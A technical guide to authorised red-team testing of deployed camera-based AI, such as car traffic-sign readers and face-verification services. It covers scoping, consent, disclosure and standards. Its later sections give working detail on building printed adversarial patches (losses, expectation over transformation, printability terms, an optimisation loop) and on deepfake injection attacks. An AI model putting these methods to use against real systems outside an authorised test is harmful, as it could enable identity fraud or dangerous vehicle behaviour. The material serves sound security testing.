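# Red-Teaming Deployed Vision Systems with Adversarial Patches, Lens Attacks and Synthetic Media

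## Deployed vision systems and the three kinds of attack

A physical AI system senses its surroundings and acts or makes decisions based on what it senses. Many such systems depend on a camera. Examples include a car that reads speed-limit signs, a warehouse robot that finds its way between shelves, and a banking app that compares a customer's face with a passport photograph. A machine-learning model interprets the camera's images, and some people would profit if it got them wrong. A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to use a real adversary's methods to make the system fail, so that its weaknesses can be found and fixed.

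Attackers have three main kinds of tool. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern appears in the scene. A lens attack changes the camera's lens or light path, which affects whatever the camera records afterwards. Synthetic media are images or video generated or altered with AI, such as deepfakes, face swaps (one person's face laid over another's) and morphs (a blend of two faces).

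A car's traffic-sign reader and a face-verification service show how differently the targets can work. The sign reader uses a camera behind the windscreen to find road signs and pass their content to the driver or the driving software. It is ordinary equipment by now. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, looked at the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of it in at least thirteen. A face-verification service compares two face images and decides whether they show the same person. (Face identification, which searches a whole database for a match, is a different task with different errors.)

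### From the scene to the decision

In the car, light from the sign passes through the windscreen and the lens and lands on a sensor. Before the sensor's raw measurements reach the model, an image signal processor, often a dedicated chip, normally fills in missing colours, removes noise, adjusts the tones and sharpens the edges. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that this step can remove a pattern meant to fool the model, strengthen it, or even create one. Their altered raw images fooled a classifier behind one automotive processor 92 per cent of the time, and were designed not to fool the same classifier behind other processors. A team that tests the car's model through a different camera is therefore testing a different system.

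The finished image goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label, such as "stop", and a confidence score. Other software links the detections from frame to frame, and commercial sign readers may also keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it. The result appears as an icon on the dashboard or goes to the planning software and then to the steering and brakes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can reach the brakes.

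A face-verification service makes more checks. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a 2025 paper from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, describes them for people who enrol for a digital identity from home. A phone or webcam records the face and the identity document. Before deciding, the service checks that the face is live and the recording untampered, that the document is authentic, and that the face matches the document's photograph.

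*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the steps in matching a face. The software finds the face in the image, turns and scales it to a standard position, reduces it to a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to the one from the reference photograph. Turning and scaling the face raised the accuracy of one well-known model, FaceNet, from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

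*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes a complete service of this type. The browser only records video and shows instructions, while a server analyses about 15 frames a second. One branch of the analysis scores every frame for traces of a deepfake. Another requests random actions and checks that the person performs them in time. Either a missed action or a single high-confidence trace of a deepfake fails the session, so an attacker with a perfect likeness of the victim would still have to get past both branches.

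| Stage | Traffic-sign reader | Face-verification service | Attack that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Sign at the roadside | Applicant in front of a phone or webcam | Patch; presentation attack |
| Lens and light path | Windscreen camera | Phone or webcam lens | Lens attack |
| Sensor and image processor | Raw measurements become a colour image | The same | None of the three, but this stage can weaken or strengthen the earlier ones |
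| Transfer to the model | Link inside the car | App or browser to server | Injection attack |
| Model | Box, label, confidence score | Liveness scores, similarity score | |
| Tracking or memory | Detections across frames, remembered signs | Scores and actions across the session | |
| Decision | Icon, warning or braking | Accept, reject or send to a human reviewer | |

### Where each attack enters

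A patch sits at the start of the path. On the road, it is usually a sticker on a real sign, or a poster that covers or imitates a whole one. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that does not exist. On a person, the pattern may be on spectacle frames, a hat, a sticker or make-up. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) reports all four from research on face recognition. In these attacks, the attacker wants either to avoid recognition (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular person (impersonation). Impersonation is a much greater threat to a verification service, because an attacker who dodges recognition only fails to log in.

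Lens attacks come one stage later. The attacker might put a translucent sticker on the glass, mount an extra optical element in front of it or scratch its protective cover. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a patch threatens every car that drives past it, whereas a tampered lens threatens one car wherever it goes. A patch trial therefore needs several vehicles, while a lens trial needs several roads. Shining light into the camera also disturbs the light path, but it requires equipment nearby at the right moment. Projecting a pattern onto a sign is more like a patch attack, except that the attacker can turn the pattern off.

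An attacker can get synthetic media into a vision system in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the fake to the real camera, for instance by playing a deepfake on a tablet. Printed photographs and silicone masks are also presentation attacks, but they need no AI. In an injection attack, software such as a virtual camera feeds the fake into the service in place of the real camera's output. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, describe this as inserting media between the capture point and the component that makes the comparison. The same deepfake file can be used in both attacks, but a file played on a screen passes through the real camera's lens, sensor and image processor, while an injected file skips them. Test results for one attack are therefore weak evidence about the other.

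### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which changes to an image push the model towards an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical AI systems, lists the usual workarounds. These include querying the target and learning from its answers, and building the attack on a surrogate model that the testers can inspect before trying it on the target. The surrogate method works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a pattern made for one model also fools another.

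Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, but authors define it differently. Wei, Pu and colleagues use the term for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for transfer attacks, which most others call black-box. The safest course is for a team to record what it could see and query instead of using a colour label.

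Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials that cause the defined failure:

ASR = attack trials that cause the defined failure ÷ all attack trials

Whether an attack succeeds depends largely on how failure is defined. A detector that misses a sign in one frame and a car that never shows the sign on its dashboard have both failed, but the second failure is much harder to cause.

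Outsiders cannot inspect commercial sign readers, so Wang and colleagues used them to test how well attacks transfer. They built published hiding attacks on open surrogate models and tried them on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 showed no successful attack. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that had introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time against a particular car's function, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20 per cent. Results on a surrogate can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack works on a commercial system. The overall rate also describes none of the individual cars, because the sign reader in a vulnerable car fails reliably.

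### Digital and physical tests

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model with the captured image. A digital test skips manufacture and capture. The red team pastes the pattern into image files and runs the model on them, which is inexpensive and allows thousands of identical trials. A physical test includes all four steps, and the pattern degrades because printers cannot reproduce every colour, and distance, angle and lighting distort what the camera records. Wei, Pu and colleagues conclude that digital patches are generally more effective than printed ones.

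Which test is more realistic depends on the system. Guesmi and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls only the surroundings, not the sensors or the data inside the system. That seems right for a car on a public road. It is wrong for a face-verification service, because the applicant owns the phone, and injection gives an attacker the same control over pixels that a digital test assumes. A digital test can therefore come very close to the actual attack on a face service, while it only approximates an attack on a sign reader.

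### History

Research on these attacks began with image files. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people overlook the changes, but a neural network that classified the originals correctly misclassifies them. Kurakin and colleagues then printed such images, photographed the prints and showed that the effect could survive. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Brown and colleagues proposed the adversarial patch in 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on traffic signs in 2018, and Li and colleagues put a translucent patterned sticker on the camera lens in 2019. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues, the methods spread from 2019 onwards to clothing, 3D-printed objects, lasers and infrared light. Almost all the early attacks were on research models. Wang and colleagues compared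 six studies of printed attacks on traffic signs from between 2017 and 2024, and found that only two had tested a commercial car, each using a single car model.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and certification

An accuracy benchmark runs a system on a fixed set of ordinary inputs and counts the errors. Accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs, has risen from 97 to more than 99.8 per cent, according to a survey by Kilany and Mahfouz that is largely about how to fool such models. A model that scores well on this benchmark can still be fooled, because nobody in the photographs was trying to deceive a computer and an attacker searches for the rare input on which the model fails.

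Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming. A University at Albany glossary (2019) defines it as authorised evaluators mimicking real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The glossary defines red-teaming as simulating an adversary's decisions or behaviour and using the measured results to improve the defence. NIST's *red team* entry adds that the team should demonstrate the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders. The two practices overlap. A penetration tester might discover that a face-verification app accepts a virtual camera and report the flaw. A red team would also ask which face swaps pass the liveness check, for whose faces, and what an impostor could do with the account.

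Certification has a fixed procedure and a pass mark. NIST's guidelines, for example, allow a false match, in which the system takes two people for one, at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and a false non-match, in which it fails to recognise the right person, at most once in 100. The system must also accept fewer than 7 per cent of impostors' presentation attacks. The guidelines require periodic tests by independent bodies, and in Europe a standard for identity checks makes tests against both presentation and injection attacks mandatory from the end of 2026. Fixed procedures let buyers compare products, so the laboratory cannot improvise much, but a red team has to. If a product accepts 6 per cent of presentation attacks, it meets the NIST requirement, and a red team would spend its weeks on the attacks that still succeed.

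Since the arrival of chatbots, many people have taken AI red-teaming to mean typing prompts until a language model misbehaves. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this narrower usage leaves out every system that is not a language model. The older meaning from security is the useful one for a camera system.

### People and surroundings as test variables

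A success rate measured on two colleagues in one office covers only those two faces under that lighting. The perturbation that deceives a face-verification model differs from one person to another, as Kilany and Mahfouz note, and an impersonation attempt involves two people, the attacker and the target. An attack that works every time for two volunteers out of ten and never for the other eight has a success rate of 20 per cent, the same as an attack that works one time in five for everybody, but the two require different repairs.

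Ordinary errors also vary between people. NIST allows no demographic group an error rate more than 25 per cent worse than the overall rate, so a service that wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of genuine users may not reject more than 0.75 per cent in any group. That limit covers the matching software's ordinary errors, but finding out whether a face swap or a pair of printed glasses works equally well across the same groups takes attack trials with people from those groups.

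Lighting alone can determine whether an attack works. Wei, Pu and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues projected adversarial patterns onto faces and identified strong ambient light and poor head poses as causes of failure. The scratched lens that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, needs a bright, compact light source, such as an oncoming headlight or a glint off bodywork, to throw a streak across the image and disturb the model's estimate of distance. The effect is weak in diffuse light, so a team that tested the car only on an overcast morning would probably find nothing wrong.

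## Setting the scope, the attacker and the rules of the exercise

Before anyone prints a patch or makes a deepfake, the red team and the system's owner have to agree on which attacker to imitate and what the team may do. These choices determine what a result means, because a face-verification service that withstands two weeks of attempts by outsiders might still be fooled within a day by a former employee who kept a copy of the model.

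### Model alone or whole system

Testing the model alone is cheap and helps locate faults. If the detector misses a sign in an image file, the lens and the tracking software did not cause the error. Testing the whole system costs more and yields fewer trials, but it includes every component that might correct the model's errors or cause the system to fail. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA, the US military's research agency, says testers have focused too much on the model. An attacker can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the software that trains and delivers the model.

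DARPA's call for research proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in the field, because the researchers controlled the input and usually had the model's weights. This is reasonable when a team takes one attack on one model from the laboratory to a wet road, but not when the laboratory model is a surrogate for the deployed one. Wang and colleagues found that a commercial car can be more vulnerable than surrogate results suggest. The best use of model tests is probably to search for promising attacks, which the team then confirms on the deployed system. If the search finds nothing, the team should try another surrogate before it cancels the road trials.

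The team also needs to decide where the "whole system" ends. Many face-verification services send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. If the scope leaves out the reviewer, the team won't learn what happens to deepfakes that the software flags as suspicious but doesn't reject.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker on face recognition by four properties: the kind of change the attacker makes (such as altering pixels in a file or wearing an accessory on the face), knowledge of the training data and the network's design, the goal, and whether the attacker tailors a pattern to one image or needs it to work across many. The same scheme applies to road signs with little change. For attacks in the physical world, physical access, time and money also matter.

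The goal should name a consequence that somebody would pay for or suffer from. For example, "Make the car display 80 where the sign reads 30" gives the team a specific result to optimise for and lets the owner judge whether they achieved it. "Make the sign reader err" is too loose, because almost any odd output would count as a success afterwards.

Giving the red team the model's weights (white-box access) partly makes up for its limited time, since the team has weeks and a determined criminal may have years. The owner also learns more from a failed white-box attack than from a failed black-box one. However, the owner may pay to repair weaknesses that no outsider could have found. A team with enough time can attack first as an outsider and then with the weights. The gap between the two results is a rough estimate of how much protection the model's secrecy provides.

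The team writes down the attacker's physical access, meaning what the attacker can touch and how close they can get. Putting a sticker on a sign takes a minute alone at the roadside, putting one over the car's camera takes a minute alone with the car, and a laser attack needs a clear line to the lens as the car approaches. *Physical Countermeasures*, from MITRE, a US non-profit that does security research for the government, puts printed patterns, disguises, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs under one heading, but a scope has to separate them because they need different kinds of access.

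It is easy to set the attacker's budget too high. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public database of attacks on AI systems, describes a man who filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie check. The verification company ID.me accepted enough of these false identities for him to collect at least $3.4 million. A scope restricted to synthetic media and optimised patterns would have excluded this attack, which did not need a deepfake.

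### Attack potential

Security evaluators combine these decisions into a number called the attack potential. They use the Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, the manual for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. The manual assigns points to five things an attack requires, and a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |
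|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | A week: 1; a month: 4; two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke items: 9 |

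Totals up to 9 are basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and anything above that is beyond high. Suppose a proficient programmer spends a month making a sticker with an open model, public information and an ordinary printer, and puts it on an unguarded sign. The attack scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for access and 0 for equipment, and the total of 8 is basic. If the sticker instead takes two months of an expert's work, restricted documents, moderately difficult access to the car and a specialised optical bench, the total is 7 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 24, which is high. The system's owner can use these totals to set the scope, such as every attack that scores up to 13, and the team can use them to show why it left an attack out.

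The five factors also appear in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, but there a low total gives a *high* rating because the rating describes how feasible the attack is. A report should therefore give both the points and the level. Biometric test standards have related scales for masks and other fakes.

A single point total is a poor measure of how difficult an adversarial patch attack is, because the first patch may take an expert two months to make, but anyone with the file can print the second. Smart card evaluators score discovering an attack separately from repeating it, and a red team would do well to do the same. The points are also a convention, so an attack with 20 points is not twice as hard as one with 10.

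### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is a two-year DARPA programme to build a red team for military vehicles that rely on AI. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the targets as ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Bastian (2025), who manages the programme, gives its hypothesis that a red team with the latest physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques should assess such systems more effectively than a team without them.

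The programme can partly test this, because the first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools and later experiments add new ones. But the same team attacks the same kind of vehicle for nine months, so practice may explain some of any improvement in its results.

The four kinds of technique are meant to be combined. A team might break into a computer to copy the model's weights (cyber), use them to compute a pattern (adversarial AI) and print it on glare-resistant material (physical). It could also disturb the sensors with emissions (electronic warfare). DARPA requires the attack to act on the AI, so altering the model's weights to make the vehicle steer wrongly is in scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. The same rule would suit a civilian team, since patch tests won't reveal problems such as insecure brakes.

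| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, perhaps thermal |
| Light | Ambient and the vehicle's own | Ambient only |
| Movement | Two dimensions, constrained | Three dimensions, unconstrained |
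| Where an attack can meet it | On predictable paths | From any direction |

The last row matters directly for patches. A team can lay a pattern beside a track that the ground vehicle must take and optimise it for a narrow range of angles, but a drone may see the same pattern from anywhere.

When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team will have to consider effects on several. A printed pattern might make open ground look like an obstacle to the camera but not affect the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Whether the vehicle slows down then depends on how its software combines the two sensors' readings. Traffic-sign reading is simpler because lidar and radar cannot read the number on a sign,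 although a stored map may supply a second value.

DARPA's solicitation offers the attackers no passwords, no backdoors in the sensors and no model weights in advance. However, the FAQ says the experiments will include white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" apparently means that the team cannot even query the model, since the bidder who asked had called it "no box". The organisers plan to release different amounts of information to see how much access matters, and will also vary how stealthy the attacks have to be.

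Time and money enter through the programme's score, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

Here P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. Take weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed with T and C both at 0.2 scores 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9. An attack that removes 90 per cent of the speed with T and C both at 0.9 scores only 2.0. An owner who cares about nothing except the worst outcome would set the last two weights to zero, and the second attack would win by 10 to 2. The choice of weights is therefore part of the threat model. (Bastian's slides pair the drone's success rate without attack with its *failure* rate under attack. Put literally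 into the formula, that would lower the score of a better attack. The solicitation compares the same measure with and without the attack, which avoids the problem.)

DARPA had planned to begin in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. SAM Daily (2026) and BidPulsar (2026), which republish US procurement notices, list February 2026 awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin under the programme's full name. HigherGov (2026), a similar site, lists 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028 for the BAE contract. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

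The ground vehicle exercise is planned for months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise for months 14 to 22, each with four experiments lasting about a week. If month 1 is February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results appear to have been published so far, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish any.

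### MITRE's attack on a face-identification service

MITRE records a smaller exercise in which its own red team tried to make a commercial face-identification service return a particular wrong identity. An entry dated 2020 on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the predecessor of ATLAS, lists the steps. The team researched the target model and used a valid account to find out which identities the model recognised. It then built a surrogate model from open data and optimised a patch on it, averaging over many simulated changes of view so that the patch would work in the physical world. Finally, it sent input containing the patch through the service's API and obtained the misidentification it wanted.

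The team never needed the weights, but the ordinary account gave it the list of people to impersonate. A scope that describes the attacker only as "black-box" would omit that access. The summary doesn't name the service or give the numbers of people and attempts, so the exercise shows that the attack was possible but not how often it works. Sending the input through a programming interface may also have bypassed any camera that a customer of the service would use.

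### Permission and safety

The team needs permission from everyone whose property or data the test touches. A bank can authorise attacks on its own app, but not on its cloud provider's servers or its face-matching supplier's. Buying a car gives the team no rights over the maker's servers or the road signs. Breaking into computers without permission is a crime under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The written permission should name the systems, accounts, dates and methods, and a person on each side who can stop the test at any hour.

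Testing on a separate copy of the service lowers the risk further. According to *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025), the internal red team at the biometrics company iProov worked in a test environment when it used face swaps and a virtual camera to pass liveness checks. The copy must have the same model versions and thresholds as the live service, or the results will describe a different system from the one customers use.

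Altered signs should be tested only on a closed track, because on a public road they could also affect passing cars. Even on the track, a false stop sign may cause sudden braking, so no vehicle should follow closely, and a trained driver must be able to override the software. The team keeps each altered sign covered between runs and checks at the end of the day that all of them have been returned.

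An exercise that uses lasers needs a dedicated laser safety officer. The international standard IEC 60825-1 classifies lasers by the harm they can do. Class 1 is safe in normal use. Class 2 relies on people blinking or looking away from visible light, a reflex that doesn't protect them from infrared because they can't see it. Road signs add a further hazard because they reflect the beam back towards the operator. A beam can also permanently damage the camera's sensor, so the team should photograph a reference scene after every laser run. Otherwise, it may mistake a damaged camera for a successful attack.

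### Consent

Both the person in front of the camera and the person whose face appears in a face swap have to consent. A real attacker would use photographs posted online because they are easy to obtain, but posting a picture is not consent to a deepfake. Volunteers can play the victims and supply the kind of pictures they normally post, which keeps the attack realistic without involving strangers.

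The EU's data protection regulation gives special protection to face data used to identify someone. Explicit consent is one legal ground for handling such data, and people may withdraw it at any time. The team therefore has to know where every copy is, including face swaps, the numerical templates that the service computes and any model trained on a volunteer's face. The service may also add suspected impostors to a fraud list, which could later prevent a volunteer who impersonated someone in a test from opening a bank account. The owner should exclude test sessions from such lists before the first attempt.

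### Disclosure

The maker should hear of a working attack before the public does. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* asks contributors to have permission to share their findings and to practise responsible disclosure, and ISO/IEC 29147 gives a general procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Software researchers often allow 90 days for a fix. That may be too short for a car maker, which has to retrain a model, check that it still reads ordinary signs and update vehicles through garages. But the attack should not stay secret indefinitely, because owners would go on relying on a system that the maker knows to be weak. A workable agreement sets a publication date, allows an extension for stated reasons and keeps printable patterns out of the public version.

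DARPA's SABER programme excludes improvements to the vehicles but expects the attackers to share feedback with the vehicle teams. A commercial owner would normally also want a retest and should budget for it at the start.

### Standards and law

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2), a technical specification published in November 2025, applies an established series of software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the system's risks. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (42119-7), also from ISO/IEC, will cover the planning and conduct of red-teaming for any kind of AI. It became a formal project in April 2025, but DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026, so suppliers cannot yet claim to follow the finished document.

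NIST's AI 100-2 (current edition, March 2025) provides a vocabulary for describing attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Under this taxonomy, adversarial patches are evasion attacks because they change the input to a trained model. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary, and it does not set a pass mark.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems that ETSI announced in January 2026, is more prescriptive. It requires developers to test a system's security before release and operators to test it before deployment, and it recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The standard binds a company only where a contract or a law refers to it.

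Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make the model err, a description that fits adversarial patches. The article probably doesn't apply directly to the sign reader or to a pure face-verification service. The Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's type-approval rules, which must take its requirements into account, and its list of high-risk biometric uses exempts systems that only confirm a claimed identity. Under the original timetable, the duties for listed uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a contract should cite the date in force on the day it is signed.

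### Scope for the traffic-sign reader

The figures in this scope and the next are examples for an owner to adjust.

| Decision | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Question | Can someone at the roadside make the car show a wrong speed limit or miss a stop sign? |
| Target | One production model with its current software, from the windscreen to the dashboard icon; at least two cars |
| Attacker | Two people with public information and an ordinary printer; ceiling of 13 points |
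| Knowledge | Four weeks as outsiders, then two weeks with the model's weights; separate results, with the ceiling lifted for the second phase |
| Physical access | May touch signs and the glass in front of a parked car's camera; may not open the car |
| Attacks | Printed patches; translucent stickers and scratches on replaceable glass; no lasers |
| Out of scope | The maker's servers, wireless links, direct control of steering or brakes |
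| Safety | Closed track, trained driver, no following vehicle, altered signs covered between runs |
| Stop if | An outsider enters the track, the driver loses the override, or an altered sign goes missing |
| Permission | Owners of the car, track and signs; the maker for the weights |
| Disclosure | Findings to the maker within five working days; publication after 90 days unless both sides agree to extend; no printable files |

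### Scope for the face-verification service

| Decision | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an impostor open an account in another person's name? |
| Target | A test copy with the live models and thresholds, from the app to the final decision, including the human reviewer |
| Attacker | One person with consumer software and photographs of the kind people post online; ceiling of 13 points |
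| Knowledge | Sees only what a customer sees; the owner logs the internal scores for later analysis |
| Physical access | Full control of the phone, none of the server |
| Attacks | Wigs, printed glasses, replayed video, face swaps through a virtual camera |
| Out of scope | Stolen passwords, bribed staff, suppliers' own servers |
| People | Adult volunteers as both impostors and victims, with written consent to each use of their faces |
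| Data | Encrypted storage, no entries on fraud lists, deletion on withdrawal or after the retest |
| Stop if | A test session reaches a real customer's record, or a synthetic face leaves the agreed systems |
| Permission | The bank, the face-matching supplier and the cloud provider |
| Disclosure | A working bypass to the bank and supplier the same day; everything else in the final report |

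## Testing with printed adversarial patches

The example scopes allow printed patterns on road signs for the sign reader and on glasses for the face-verification service. The team may try anything and discard what fails while making a patch, but it may not change the patch once scoring starts. Many published demonstrations mix these two phases, which makes their success rates hard to interpret.

### Choosing the failure

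The team begins by choosing one failure, because the optimiser needs a single quantity to push up or down.

| Failure | Example | What the optimiser does |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | The car misses a stop sign | Lowers the detector's confidence that a sign is there |
| Create | The car reports a stop sign on a wall | Raises the confidence for "stop sign" at the patch |
| Misclassify | The car reads a 30 sign as 80 | Raises the score for 80 above the score for 30 |
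| Impersonate | An impostor passes as the account holder | Raises the similarity between the impostor's face and the holder's photograph |

A patch meant to hide a person can instead make the system draw a box in the wrong place. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) attacked six object detectors and five vision-language models, which take an image together with a written request such as "find the person". They counted three outcomes as failures: no box, a box around the patch, and a box somewhere else. Under attack, one of the vision-language models, InternVL3-2B, returned no box in 56.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs and a misplaced box in 1.0 per cent. On street scenes filmed from a car, the same patch produced no box in only 4.6 per cent of images but a misplaced one in 30.8 per cent. A tester who counted only missing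 boxes would have recorded most of those street failures as successful detections. A misplaced box may also be more dangerous than a missing one, because the planning software receives a confident but wrong position for the person.

### Writing the loss

The loss is a number that shrinks as the patch gets closer to causing the failure. For a patch meant to hide an object, it is often the highest confidence the detector gives to any box for that object. For a patch meant to impersonate someone, it measures the distance between two lists of numbers, one computed from the attacker's face and one from the victim's.

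Some losses attack several parts of the detector at once. A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for one object and then discards the duplicates. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three loss terms, which lower the detector's confidence, shift the boxes away from the person and disrupt the removal of duplicates. The attack became weaker when they left out any one of the three.

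A patch that has to survive printing needs a longer formula:

p* = arg min<sub>p</sub> { E<sub>x,t</sub>[L<sub>attack</sub>(f(x ⊕ t(p)))] + αL<sub>print</sub>(p) + βL<sub>smooth</sub>(p) }

Here p is the patch, x is a training photograph and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation. The expression x ⊕ t(p) means the photograph with the transformed patch pasted into it, and f is the model. E is the average over photographs and transformations. L<sub>print</sub> and L<sub>smooth</sub> penalise patterns that are hard to print or photograph, and the weights α and β set how much they count. The optimiser looks for the patch p* that makes the total as small as possible:

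1. Fill the patch with random colours.
2. Pick a batch of photographs and a random transformation for each.
3. Transform the patch, paste it into the photographs and run the model on them.
4. Calculate the loss and how each pixel of the patch would have to change to reduce it.
5. Change every pixel slightly in that direction and return to step 2.

Liang and colleagues repeated this for 500 passes through 1,324 photographs, separately for each of the eleven models.

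### Expectation over transformation

Averaging over random transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Without it, optimisation tends to produce a pattern that works only in one exact position. Suppose one patch cuts the detector's confidence to 0.1 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from 20 degrees to the side, while another cuts it to 0.4 from both directions. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second patch scores better under EOT, even though it is less effective from straight ahead.

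The ranges of the transformations determine the conditions in which the patch works. Liang and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way and varied its brightness by 10 per cent. For driving scenes, *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also shifted the patch, changed its contrast, added noise, left random gaps to imitate obstructions and scaled it to between 0.25 and 1.25 times its original size.

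A red team should take its ranges from measurements at the test site. As a car drives from 60 metres to 10 metres from a sign, the sign's width in the image grows sixfold, which exceeds the fivefold range Guo and colleagues used. But a patch designed for wider ranges than the site requires may work less well where the attacker would use it.

### Printability and smoothness

The printability term compares each pixel with the nearest colour that the printer can produce:

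L<sub>print</sub>(p) = average over all pixels of min<sub>c</sub>(pixel − c)²

where c runs through the printable colours. If a pixel's green value is 0.9 and the closest printable green is 0.7, the pixel adds (0.2)² = 0.04 before averaging. The term therefore pushes the optimiser towards colours that will look the same on paper.

The smoothness term, also called total variation, is the average difference between neighbouring pixels:

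L<sub>smooth</sub>(p) = average of |pixel − neighbour| over all horizontal and vertical neighbours

This term discourages fine speckle, which printers reproduce badly and cameras blur. Some papers use slightly different formulas for the two terms, but for the same purpose. If the weights are too high, the patch prints well but doesn't fool any model. Liang and colleagues set both weights to 0.01 to avoid this.

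A smoothness term can strengthen an attack even when the patch is never printed. In digital tests, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, removed the term and measured mean average precision (mAP), a summary of detection accuracy that falls as an attack gets stronger. One detector's mAP rose from 29.3 to 37.8 per cent, so the attack had weakened, while the mAP of two other detectors barely changed. Presumably the term had kept the optimiser from relying on fine detail that the first detector ignores.

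In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) made the optimiser build the patch from larger areas of uniform colour. When a patch appears smaller in the image, neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns vanish, but large blocks keep their shape.
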